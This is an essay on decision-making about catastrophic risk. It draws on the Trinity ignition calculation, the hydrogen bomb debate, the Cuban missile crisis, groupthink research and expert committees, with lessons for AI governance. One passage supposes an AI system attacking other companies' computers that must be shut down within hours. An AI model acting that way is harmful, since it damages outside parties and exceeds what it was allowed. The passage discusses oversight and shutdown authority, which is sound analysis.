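Even a calculation that shows a disaster to be impossible may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when the calculated risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is the only probability a safety report can supply. The second half of the formula accounts for the possibility that the report is wrong. The first row of the table is the paper's example, and the other rows show how the result changes with different numbers.

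| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | About 2 in a billion |

In the first row, the total risk is about a thousand times the risk in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Replacing one in a billion with zero, as Bethe did when he called ignition impossible, hardly changes the total. Adding a second, independent argument for safety lowers it much more. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, as in the last row.

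A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe a safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, which put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. The accelerator had run for five years before two other researchers noticed a flaw that the experts had missed. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, which any living observer would see no matter how dangerous the universe was. The two researchers' corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

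The risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. Lowering it from one in 1,000 to one in a million, as in the third row, reduces the total risk about 500-fold, and the formula doesn't determine which value to use. For atmospheric ignition, a low value seems right. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller exaggerated the danger at nearly every step, so with most mistakes the safety margin would have been smaller than they calculated, but the air still would not have burned.

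*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* reports that Ord and others have called Trinity reckless because the calculations could have been wrong. It replies that the physicists at least checked, which many people in a wartime race would not have done. Both points have merit. The calculation was careful, but only people working for the project reviewed it before Trinity, and Compton, who had asked for certainty, apparently never saw Bethe's figures. An independent review would have been a small burden compared with what was at stake.

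The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test shows that excellent physicists could get an important calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded the device at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Part of the fuel was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. Fast neutrons broke it apart, producing tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

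Bravo's yield was about 2.5 times the middle of the predicted range. An error of that size in LA-602's estimate of fusion energy would have more than cancelled the lowest safety factor of 1.6. The air still would not have ignited, because no bomb came near the temperature at which that factor applied. Bravo's designers were also aiming for the most accurate prediction, whereas LA-602 was meant to give a safe overestimate. Anyone who relies on a calculation of catastrophic risk should therefore ask whether it was meant to be the most accurate prediction or a safe overestimate.

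### The committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Teller and several other physicists called for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, consulted its scientific advisers. Oppenheimer chaired this group, and eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October. They heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an intelligence official and a senior diplomat, among others.

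The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. The same report recommended expanding the supply of bomb material and making atomic weapons for the battlefield, so the committee was not objecting to nuclear weapons in general. It thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but warned that only a test could show whether a design worked. It also warned that a working design would have no upper limit on its power, because deuterium was cheap and engineers could keep adding more.

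They disagreed about what the United States should promise, and explained why in two annexes. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". They called it a possible "weapon of genocide" and thought its dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They argued that if the Soviet Union used one, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. They hoped American restraint would set an example.

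Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the bomb even more strongly, as "an evil thing considered in any light", but their position depended partly on other countries. They wanted the President to invite all nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that the pledge would have some protection against violations even without inspectors, because a country could not get far without a test, which other countries would probably detect. They had good evidence that tests could be detected, since American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet atomic test only weeks earlier.

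The agreement against an all-out effort was less complete than it looked. The absent member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he deplored the prospect of the bomb but could not conclude that the country should not work on it. Most of the eight men at the meeting had worked on wartime weapons, and several ran universities or laboratories. Because they had so much in common, their unanimity was, by the reasoning of the jury theorem, weaker evidence than agreement among eight unconnected people would have been.

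Oppenheimer later struggled to explain the report. In 1954, at a hearing that ended with the loss of his security clearance, he said that he and his colleagues had told the Commission that their opposition was not unqualified or permanent. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* records that the government's lawyer, Roger Robb, then reminded him of the word "never". Oppenheimer conceded that the annex opposed the whole programme and not only a crash effort. Without the report, a historian relying on his testimony would have got the committee's position wrong.

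### Truman's decision

The five commissioners split three to two against going ahead. According to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they told Truman in November that they could not settle the question themselves, although they normally took full responsibility for decisions on new weapons. They attached the scientists' report, so this objection reached the top decision-maker in writing, unlike the engineers' warning before the Challenger launch.

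Truman appointed a committee of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and Commission chairman David Lilienthal. Johnson wanted the bomb and Lilienthal opposed a rush to build it, so Acheson had the deciding voice. He doubted that the United States could persuade a hostile rival to disarm by setting an example. The full committee met only twice. Meanwhile, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in a paper to Truman that the country could not accept a Soviet monopoly of the weapon.

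On 31 January 1950 the committee recommended determining whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible and conducting a wider review of American strategy. Lilienthal signed the recommendation but told the President his objections. The committee's meeting with Truman lasted about seven minutes. According to an official who was there, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When told they could, he said the United States had no choice.

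That conclusion does not follow from the answer. The six scientists in the majority had argued that atomic weapons would be enough to deter the Soviet Union from using a hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi had proposed a way to find out whether the Soviet Union would refrain from developing one. Truman may have weighed both arguments beforehand, but neither seems to have been discussed much at the meeting where the decision was made.

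He also committed the country before anyone knew how to build the weapon. Six months later, physicists at Los Alamos still could not say whether any version would work, according to the laboratory's *Status of Thermonuclear Development* (1950). In early 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses the fusion fuel before igniting it. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviet Union would eventually succeed too, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. The United States exploded its first full hydrogen device, with a force of about 10 megatons, on 1 November 1952.

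### What Congress and the public knew

Congress had a say through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. In the autumn of 1949, its chairman, Brien McMahon, told its staff to study the hydrogen bomb, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950) later disclosed. He also pressed Truman to build it. The elected politicians who took part pushed for speed, and other members of Congress had no official access to the debate.

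The public learned of the project by accident when Edwin Johnson, a senator on the Joint Committee, said on television on 1 November 1949 that American scientists wanted a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Newspapers reported the story later that month. The scientific advisers had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement explaining how much destruction the bomb would cause. Truman instead announced his decision in a few sentences, and the government kept most of the advisers' report secret until 1974.

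Most open argument among scientists came after the announcement. Bethe (1950) published his objections in *The Hydrogen Bomb* in April, more than two months later. When *Scientific American* printed a version of his article, the Commission made the magazine destroy about 3,000 copies. Many people got their first clear idea of the weapon from Castle Bravo's fallout in 1954. According to *experiment in annihilation*, an early account of that test, the fallout broke the programme's secrecy.

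A public debate might not have stopped the bomb. In polls in early 1950, most Americans supported building it, although they answered after the President had decided and without having seen the scientists' case. A longer debate might have drawn more attention to the idea of a mutual pledge, an alternative to both building the bomb and simply renouncing it.

### Soviet archives and who judged well

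After Soviet archives opened in the 1990s, historians could judge much better what American restraint might have achieved. Soviet physicists had proposed work on a fusion bomb in December 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on American ideas about it, and in June 1948 the Soviet government ordered a formal study. Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist on the project, devised a bomb with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium later that year, before Truman had decided whether to pursue a hydrogen bomb.

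His announcement still seems to have affected the Soviet program. Less than four weeks later, on 26 February 1950, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to move from studying the hydrogen bomb to developing it. The timing suggests a response but does not prove one, since the earlier study was already making progress. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken any American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. He was well placed to judge how Soviet leaders thought, though he never had to advise Stalin on such an offer.

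The table compares the main judgements of 1949 and 1950 with what people now know.

| Question | Judgement at the time | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Could the United States build it? | The scientific advisers gave it a better than even chance within five years | It took three years, with a design that nobody had in 1949 |
| Could the Soviet Union build it soon? | Six advisers thought this far from certain within a decade; Truman's committee told him it could | A layered bomb in 1953 and a bomb like the American design in 1955 |
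| Would the Soviet Union follow an American example? | Six advisers hoped so; Acheson doubted it | Soviet research had begun years earlier, and Sakharov agreed with Acheson |
| Would a pledge against testing have held? | Fermi and Rabi thought it worth trying | Nobody tried it |
| Were atomic bombs enough to deter an attack? | All eight advisers thought so; the Joint Chiefs did not | Historians still disagree |

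The scientists did well on the question closest to their expertise, although their forecast came true because of a later discovery, not the designs they had studied. Six of them underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could catch up, which Truman's advisers judged better. Neither the physicists nor anyone else in Washington had special knowledge of Stalin's plans, and the advisers may have been right mainly because they assumed the worst.

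In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York concluded that the scientists' opposition to the bomb had been basically correct, although he had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. He argued that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up in time, because it had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union. The United States also tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb in November 1952. It was about 33 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and could have destroyed most of a large city without any fusion fuel.

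Soviet archives weaken the case for leading by example more than the case for a pledge. Fermi and Rabi needed Stalin to prefer a world where neither country tested a hydrogen bomb to one where both did. They did not need him to be trustworthy or to stop laboratory research, and they expected to catch him if he cheated. Sakharov's view suggests that Stalin would have refused or cheated, but a refusal would have delayed the American programme, which still lacked a workable design, by a few months at most.

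Nobody can judge the disagreement about values in the same way. Fermi and Rabi thought it was wrong to begin developing the hydrogen bomb, however useful it might be, while the Joint Chiefs thought it was wrong to leave the country exposed. There has been no nuclear war since then, but that does not show that the Joint Chiefs were right. The bomb may have helped to prevent a war, or the world may have been lucky.

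### Two precedents for AI

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) draws lessons from the bomb's history for people developing AI. Of the two cases, atmospheric ignition is the better precedent for defenders of decisions by small groups. The question had one right answer, physicists understood most of the forces involved, and a handful of specialists reached that answer quickly. The wider public could not have improved the calculation, but it had a strong claim to a say in how much uncertainty to accept.

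AI developers cannot yet do a similar calculation, because they have no theory for comparing a model's power to cause harm with the forces that would stop it. Without one, they cannot produce anything like a safety factor. Suppose a lab's safety argument put the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but the argument had a one in ten chance of being flawed, and the risk was 1% if it was flawed. The total risk would be about one in 1,000. Lowering the one in a million figure would barely change that total, but an independent team that found and repaired the flaws could reduce it greatly.

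The hydrogen bomb decision is the closer parallel to the decision on whether to race to build powerful AI. Lab leaders and officials who say that China will build it anyway are using the argument that persuaded Truman. The Soviet record shows that this claim can be true, so critics should not dismiss it as an excuse. It also shows that a country still has several options when its rival can build the weapon, including a conditional pledge and a slower programme whose pace depends on the evidence.

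A pledge about AI would be harder to check than the one Fermi and Rabi proposed. A hydrogen bomb test throws debris into the atmosphere that other countries can collect, whereas a company or government can train a model inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Countries would need another way to detect violations, such as monitoring advanced chips or placing inspectors inside the labs, before they could rely on catching them.

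## Studies of small groups in international crises

Truman made his final decision on the hydrogen bomb in a meeting of about seven minutes. In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy took most of a week to decide how to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, consulting a small group of advisers in secret. The crisis ended without a war, and it is the favourite example of people who defend concentrated decisions. Historians can examine Kennedy's deliberations unusually closely because he secretly recorded many of the meetings. In *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Welch and Blight say the recorded discussions were candid because hardly anyone in the room knew about the taping.

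### The missile crisis on tape

An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. The group he assembled became known as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000. A first exchange could have had 50,000 to 100,000 times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb.

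By the end of the first meeting, Kennedy had said that the United States would certainly attack the missiles from the air. The group mostly discussed how large the attack should be. That evening Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, suggested a naval blockade. He also said that the missiles were more of a domestic political problem than a military one, but his colleagues spent little time considering whether to leave the missiles in place.

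Several arguments changed members' minds over the next four days. George Ball, a senior diplomat, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, and the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, took up the comparison. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile. Members split into smaller groups, wrote rival plans and criticised each other's. Kennedy stayed away from some of these sessions, which made it easier to disagree. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted a large air strike, and General Curtis LeMay told Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as appeasing Hitler at Munich. Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October, in a meeting he did not record, and announced it on television two days later.

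An even smaller group decided the settlement. The United States had Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet Union. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, privately offered to remove his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next day he publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiters too. Most of ExComm opposed this trade because it would look like selling out an ally under threat. Kennedy was recorded arguing that most people would think it fair. That evening he met about eight of his advisers and sent Robert Kennedy to tell the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove the Jupiters within months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. Khrushchev announced the following morning that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba, and the rest of ExComm did not know about the deal.

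The public didn't know about the deal either. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* says the first insiders to write about the crisis described a heroic president and his brother making the Soviets back down. The Arms Control Association says President Kennedy's memoirists sometimes knowingly deceived readers. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, admitted that he had cut the explicit deal from Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir.

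The tapes therefore support part of the defenders' case. A few people, working in private, had time to abandon a dangerous first idea, and Kennedy said that December that they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had been forced to act within a day. But on 27 October Kennedy's judgement was better than the majority's, and he would have rejected the trade if he had followed their view. The case is better evidence for having a cautious leader than for the wisdom of small groups, and giving one person the final say doesn't guarantee that the person will be cautious.

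### Tactical weapons, a submarine and luck

The Soviet Union had about 42,000 troops in Cuba, roughly four times the American intelligence estimate, and nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use. American photographs had shown launchers for one type of short-range rocket, but ExComm did not know that nuclear warheads for it had arrived. Former Soviet officials revealed this at a conference in 1992. The Joint Chiefs had wanted air strikes followed by an invasion, and American troops might have landed within range of the nuclear weapons. Moscow had ordered its commander not to use them without permission, but an attack could have cut his communications.

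The blockade was dangerous too. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later recalled that the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Orlov said that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped to calm the captain. Other Soviet submariners have disputed parts of this story, and accounts differ on whether the most dangerous moment came before or after the submarine surfaced.

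On the same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot. ExComm had agreed earlier in the week to retaliate if a plane was shot down. Its members assumed that Khrushchev had ordered the attack, but Kennedy decided to wait.

Kennedy was skilled at leaving room for what he did not know. He chose the option that gave Khrushchev time to respond, and he did not retaliate after the plane was lost. But he could not have allowed for one submarine captain's state of mind, and his cautious policy led to the confrontation with that submarine. Sorensen reported that Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and one in two.

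One peaceful ending is weak evidence of a good decision process. Suppose a good process would avoid war 90% of the time in such a crisis and a poor one 60% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely, and then learned only that there was no war, should raise their estimate that the process was good from 50% to 60%.

### The Bay of Pigs

Eighteen months earlier, Kennedy had approved an invasion of Cuba by about 1,400 exiles whom the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had trained. They landed at the Bay of Pigs on 17 April 1961, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. McNamara, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and national security adviser McGeorge Bundy took part in both decisions.

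The CIA officials who designed the Bay of Pigs invasion were also President Kennedy's main source on whether it would work, and they didn't consult the agency's own analysts. The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The general who oversaw the assessment later said he had meant about 30%, but nobody had put a number in the report. The Cuban exiles in the landing force were supposed to escape to the mountains if the landing failed, but Kennedy moved the landing site, which put about 80 miles of difficult country between them and the mountains. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, opposed the plan in writing but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for not saying more.

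Comparing the Bay of Pigs invasion with the Cuban missile crisis is more informative than comparing two different governments, because the president and many of his advisers were the same. But other things had changed by 1962. Kennedy had replaced the CIA's leaders and learned to distrust confident briefings, and he had photographs of the missile sites. In 1961, some CIA planners had expected him to send in American forces once the exiles were in trouble. Part of the failure may therefore have come from officials concealing what they expected, which better discussion among the others might not have fixed.

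### Groupthink and its tests

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed the theory of groupthink in 1971, and developed it in two books, to explain how capable people could have approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) summarises the theory. A close-knit group is at risk of groupthink if it is cut off from outsiders, has members with similar backgrounds, has a leader who pushes a favourite option, lacks orderly procedures or is under severe stress. Its members then begin to value agreement more than assessing the alternatives realistically. They feel invulnerable, silence their own doubts, put pressure on dissenters and shield the leader from bad news. As a result, they consider too few options and do not plan for failure, which makes a bad outcome more likely.

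Janis contrasted fiascos such as the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam with two successes, the Cuban missile crisis and the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe. He knew how each case had ended when he looked for symptoms of groupthink, so hindsight could have affected his judgment, as it affects inquiries.

Later researchers checked Janis's cases. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes a 1989 reanalysis in which Clark McCauley divided the missile crisis into two decisions. ExComm quickly decided that it needed a tough military response, which McCauley classified as groupthink, and then chose carefully among the options. McCauley also counted how many of eight risk factors each decision had. The choice of a blockade had five, as many as the Bay of Pigs, while the unpreparedness at Pearl Harbor had only three. The number of risk factors therefore did not separate the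 good decisions from the bad.

In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied ten decisions more systematically, comparing historians' accounts of each with descriptions of an ideal groupthink case and an ideal careful one. Their results agreed with Janis's classification of his seven cases. Faulty structure and procedures predicted groupthink, but close-knit groups and stressful situations did not. The failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 did not fit the groupthink pattern, which suggests that a fairly careful process can still end in disaster.

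Laboratory experiments also give little support to the idea that close-knit groups decide badly. They give much more support to the warning about leaders, since groups whose leaders announced a preference early tended to propose fewer solutions and discuss fewer facts. Aldag and Fuller object that this finding is partly true by definition, because a group whose leader prevents it from exploring alternatives will leave alternatives unexplored.

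Groupthink theory as a whole has done badly in tests. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) reports an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. The results supported two and were significantly opposite to seven others. *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999) studied 30 teams facing crises at work and found that one cluster of supposed groupthink symptoms was associated with better performance. The theory does have partial support from Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, who produced poor decisions in the laboratory by making people feel like a group and threatening their self-esteem.

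Critics of the AI labs should therefore be careful with the word. Employees who share a mission and like one another do not necessarily make worse decisions. Evidence that their chief executive commits to a launch date before hearing the test results would be more worrying.

### Nineteen crises and their outcomes

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, studied 19 crises that American presidents faced after the Second World War to test whether careful decisions usually turn out better, which a handful of famous cases cannot show. They scored the decision-making in each crisis for seven faults, such as considering too few alternatives or searching poorly for information. Outside experts separately rated how each crisis had affected American interests and international conflict. Crises with more faults tended to end worse on both measures.

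With only 19 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.46, on a scale from −1 to 1, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Misjudging one or two cases can also change the result noticeably.

Welch's *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989) challenged the study through its best-documented case, the missile crisis. Welch argued that Herek and colleagues had relied on sources that new evidence showed to be incomplete, and he questioned both their conclusions and their criteria for a good process. The Jupiter deal illustrates the problem, because Bundy did not describe the small meeting that approved it until 1988. Researchers working a year earlier could not have known that most of ExComm had no part in the final bargain. If the best-documented case was open to this objection, the scores for less documented cases deserve even less confidence. Herek and colleagues defended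 their work in a reply, *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989).

Another possible explanation is that easy crises produce both orderly meetings and good results. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, tested this with 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They coded the situation (including stress and time limits), the group's structure, and how the group handled information, and 21 foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. Group structure and the handling of information were related to outcomes, while the situation mattered very little, which makes this explanation less likely. But hindsight is a problem in this study too, because the coders worked from case studies whose writers usually knew the outcome.

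*Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) re-examined the original 19 crises and found that the main sources of the faults included leaders with no tradition of impartiality and groups with no tradition of methodical procedure. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (Keller, Yang and James, 2022) found that leaders' traits and the structure of their advisory groups helped to explain how much violence the United States used, even after accounting for factors such as the difference in power between the two sides.

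More care is not always better, however. *Tell It Like It Is* (Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, 2014) draws on interviews with ten heads of federal organisations whom experts considered outstanding and ten chosen mostly at random. Both groups described seeking dissent and gathering information in much the same way. The outstanding executives valued decisiveness more, which led Kelman and colleagues to suggest that too much analysis may be at least as great a danger in government as groupthink. Twenty people's descriptions of their own habits are weak evidence, and none of the twenty worked in foreign policy. Experts may also notice decisive executives more easily.

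### Facts that only one member knows

A group can reach a bad decision, even without pressure to agree, if its members never mention what they alone know. Psychologists test this with a "hidden profile", in which the facts that all members know favour the wrong option. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives the example of three judges choosing between two job candidates.

| Information | Candidate A | Candidate B |
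|---|---|---|
| What each judge knows | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses |
| What all three know together | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

All the judges know A's weaknesses and B's strengths, but each knows two strengths of A and two weaknesses of B that the others don't. Every judge starts out preferring B. If they vote without discussion, B wins unanimously. They would find out that A is better only if they shared all their facts.

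Groups are bad at pooling information that only individual members hold. People mention and repeat shared facts more often than facts that only they know. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts needed to identify it were split among members (a "hidden profile") than when everyone had all the information. That figure compares two kinds of task, so it does not give the share of groups that fail. Larger groups talk for longer and cover more of the shared information, but they don't necessarily bring out more of the facts that only one person holds.

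*Quality of group decisions by board members* applies the same finding to company boards and notes that groups tend to stick with what most members preferred before the discussion. A board committee that reads only management's summary of a safety test would start its discussion with management's preference.

Experimenters design these tasks so that first impressions mislead. In ordinary decisions the shared facts may support the right choice, so groups probably fail less often than in the laboratory. The experiments also concern facts that at least one group member knows. Nobody on ExComm knew about the torpedo on B-59, so discussion would not have revealed it.

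Leaders can greatly affect whether a group reaches the right answer. Kelman and colleagues cite a 1952 experiment with groups in which only one member had the right answer. When the leader encouraged everyone to give an opinion, 76% of the groups got it right, compared with 36% when the leader was inactive. A leader who wants good advice should therefore hold back their own preference and draw out other people's views.

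### Conditions inside labs and governments

The groups that did well had information from more than one source. Kennedy could weigh the Joint Chiefs' enthusiasm for an air strike against the air force's doubts, and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, could tell him how Khrushchev might react. An AI lab's executives depend mostly on their own staff's tests, and outside evaluators have only begun to get comparable access. In Washington, Trump appointed the FTC chairman to the force that manages relations with AI companies, which brought a possible independent critic into the inner circle.

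Outsiders find it harder to judge whether members of a group are free to disagree. Even Kennedy's advisers did not always tolerate dissent. When Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, suggested giving up the Jupiter missiles on 20 October, colleagues attacked him, and a magazine article later quoted an unnamed official accusing him of wanting another Munich. By then, Kennedy had secretly made much the same concession. OpenAI's employees could email warnings to executives, but the later dismissal of three safety researchers may have made others less willing to speak up.

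Making people answer for a decision may help. Esser describes an experiment in which groups that had to account for their choice found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and made less risky decisions. A follow-up found similar effects among men but not among women. These results give some support to the critics' demand for named decision-makers who must answer warnings in writing.

Nobody outside the labs knows whether the chief executives hold back their own views in private meetings. In public, they often commit to products and schedules early, and Trump has committed to winning the AI race. A subordinate who doubts a launch would then have to argue against the leader's public position.

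How much time leaders have depends, more than the other conditions do, on what kind of problem AI is. *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Renshon and Renshon, 2008) describes an experiment in which two groups had equal time for a task, but researchers told one group that it would have to hurry. That group came up with fewer alternatives and thought less about consequences. Leaders who keep telling their staff that they are in a race could therefore make decisions worse even when there is enough time to decide carefully.

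Renshon and Renshon also point out that more time doesn't guarantee better judgement. Many of the officials who handled the missile crisis well went on to escalate the war in Vietnam over several years, which Janis counted among the clearest fiascos he studied. When a policy lasts for years, officials have more chances to correct mistakes but also more past decisions to defend.

Most AI development resembles a policy carried out over years. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, and data centres take years to build. That gives a lab time to ask outsiders to examine its evidence and a legislature time to hold hearings, neither of which was practical for ExComm. The missile crisis is a better precedent for an incident such as an AI system attacking other companies' computers, when a few people may have only hours to shut it down. It supports giving them the authority to shut the system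 down, but not letting them decide alone how fast AI should advance over a decade.

The distinction would no longer hold if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a few weeks mattered as much as a decade does now. Small groups would then have to make long-term decisions as quickly as they do in a crisis, with no time to choose evaluators or agree on who could object. Labs and governments that take this possibility seriously have a reason to settle those matters beforehand.

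## The track record of expert committees and forecasters

When a decision can wait for weeks or months, leaders have time to ask outside experts. People who defend decision-making by small groups often cite expert committees as proof that a few informed people judge risk well. A committee raises a false alarm when it warns of a danger that doesn't exist, and makes a miss when it overlooks a real one. The table applies these terms to four well-known cases.

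| Body | Question | Answer | Error, on later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar meeting, 1975 | How can biologists safely combine DNA from different species? | Under strict containment, with a few experiments off limits | Mostly a false alarm |
| Rasmussen reactor study, 1975 | How often will American reactors have serious accidents, and how many people will die? | One meltdown in about 20,000 years of a reactor's operation | Probably a miss on frequency |
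| Southwood working party, 1988–89 | Does mad cow disease endanger people? | "Most unlikely" | Miss |
| US biosecurity board, 2011–12 | Should journals publish two studies of altered H5N1 flu in full? | No in 2011, yes in 2012 | Unknown |

### Recombinant DNA at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make "recombinant" DNA by joining DNA from different species, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments.

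The meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that it was held to review progress and discuss how to deal with the possible hazards. The scientists ranked experiments by estimated danger and matched each rank to a level of containment, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into rules for the research it funded.

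In later experiments, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that they were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Biologists have since done this work routinely for decades without causing any known epidemic. The Asilomar scientists had said only that they could not rule out a danger, and their false alarm did fairly little harm, delaying some research by a few years.

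The scientists who wrote the Asilomar rules on recombinant DNA wanted to do the experiments those rules covered. All five organisers listed in the *Organizing Committee for the International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* came from biomedical research. According to a notice in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the National Academy of Sciences chose committee members for scholarly competence and a balance of disciplines. Those criteria do not ensure a balance of interests. Self-interest does not easily explain the scientists' caution, since they were restricting their own work, but it may explain why they preferred to write the rules before Congress did.

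In *Reconsidering Asilomar*, Russo describes those present as an elite group of scientists, policymakers and journalists. A few lawyers also came and warned the scientists that they could face lawsuits. No one represented environmental groups, the laboratory technicians who would handle the bacteria, or residents near the laboratories. These groups might not have reached a different answer. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of residents, most of them not scientists, to review planned research at Harvard, and the panel let it go ahead under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's.

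The organisers left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended the meeting, and their government had already begun a secret programme to apply the new genetics to germ weapons. The scientists overestimated the danger they discussed and left out a more serious one. The meeting probably couldn't have stopped the Soviet programme, but it shows that a committee can answer its question carefully and still leave the public badly informed about the overall risk.

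### The Rasmussen study and Three Mile Island

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk from commercial reactors. The Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it supplied many of Rasmussen's staff. The team imagined a fault, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. It then multiplied the probabilities along each path to estimate the chance of a meltdown.

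This multiplication understates the risk if the analysts have not allowed for events that can disable several systems at once. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that disabled several systems. Rasmussen's team still published a confident summary that October. It compared the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people with the chance that a meteor would.

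In September 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimated risks were too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation, withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979. In March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

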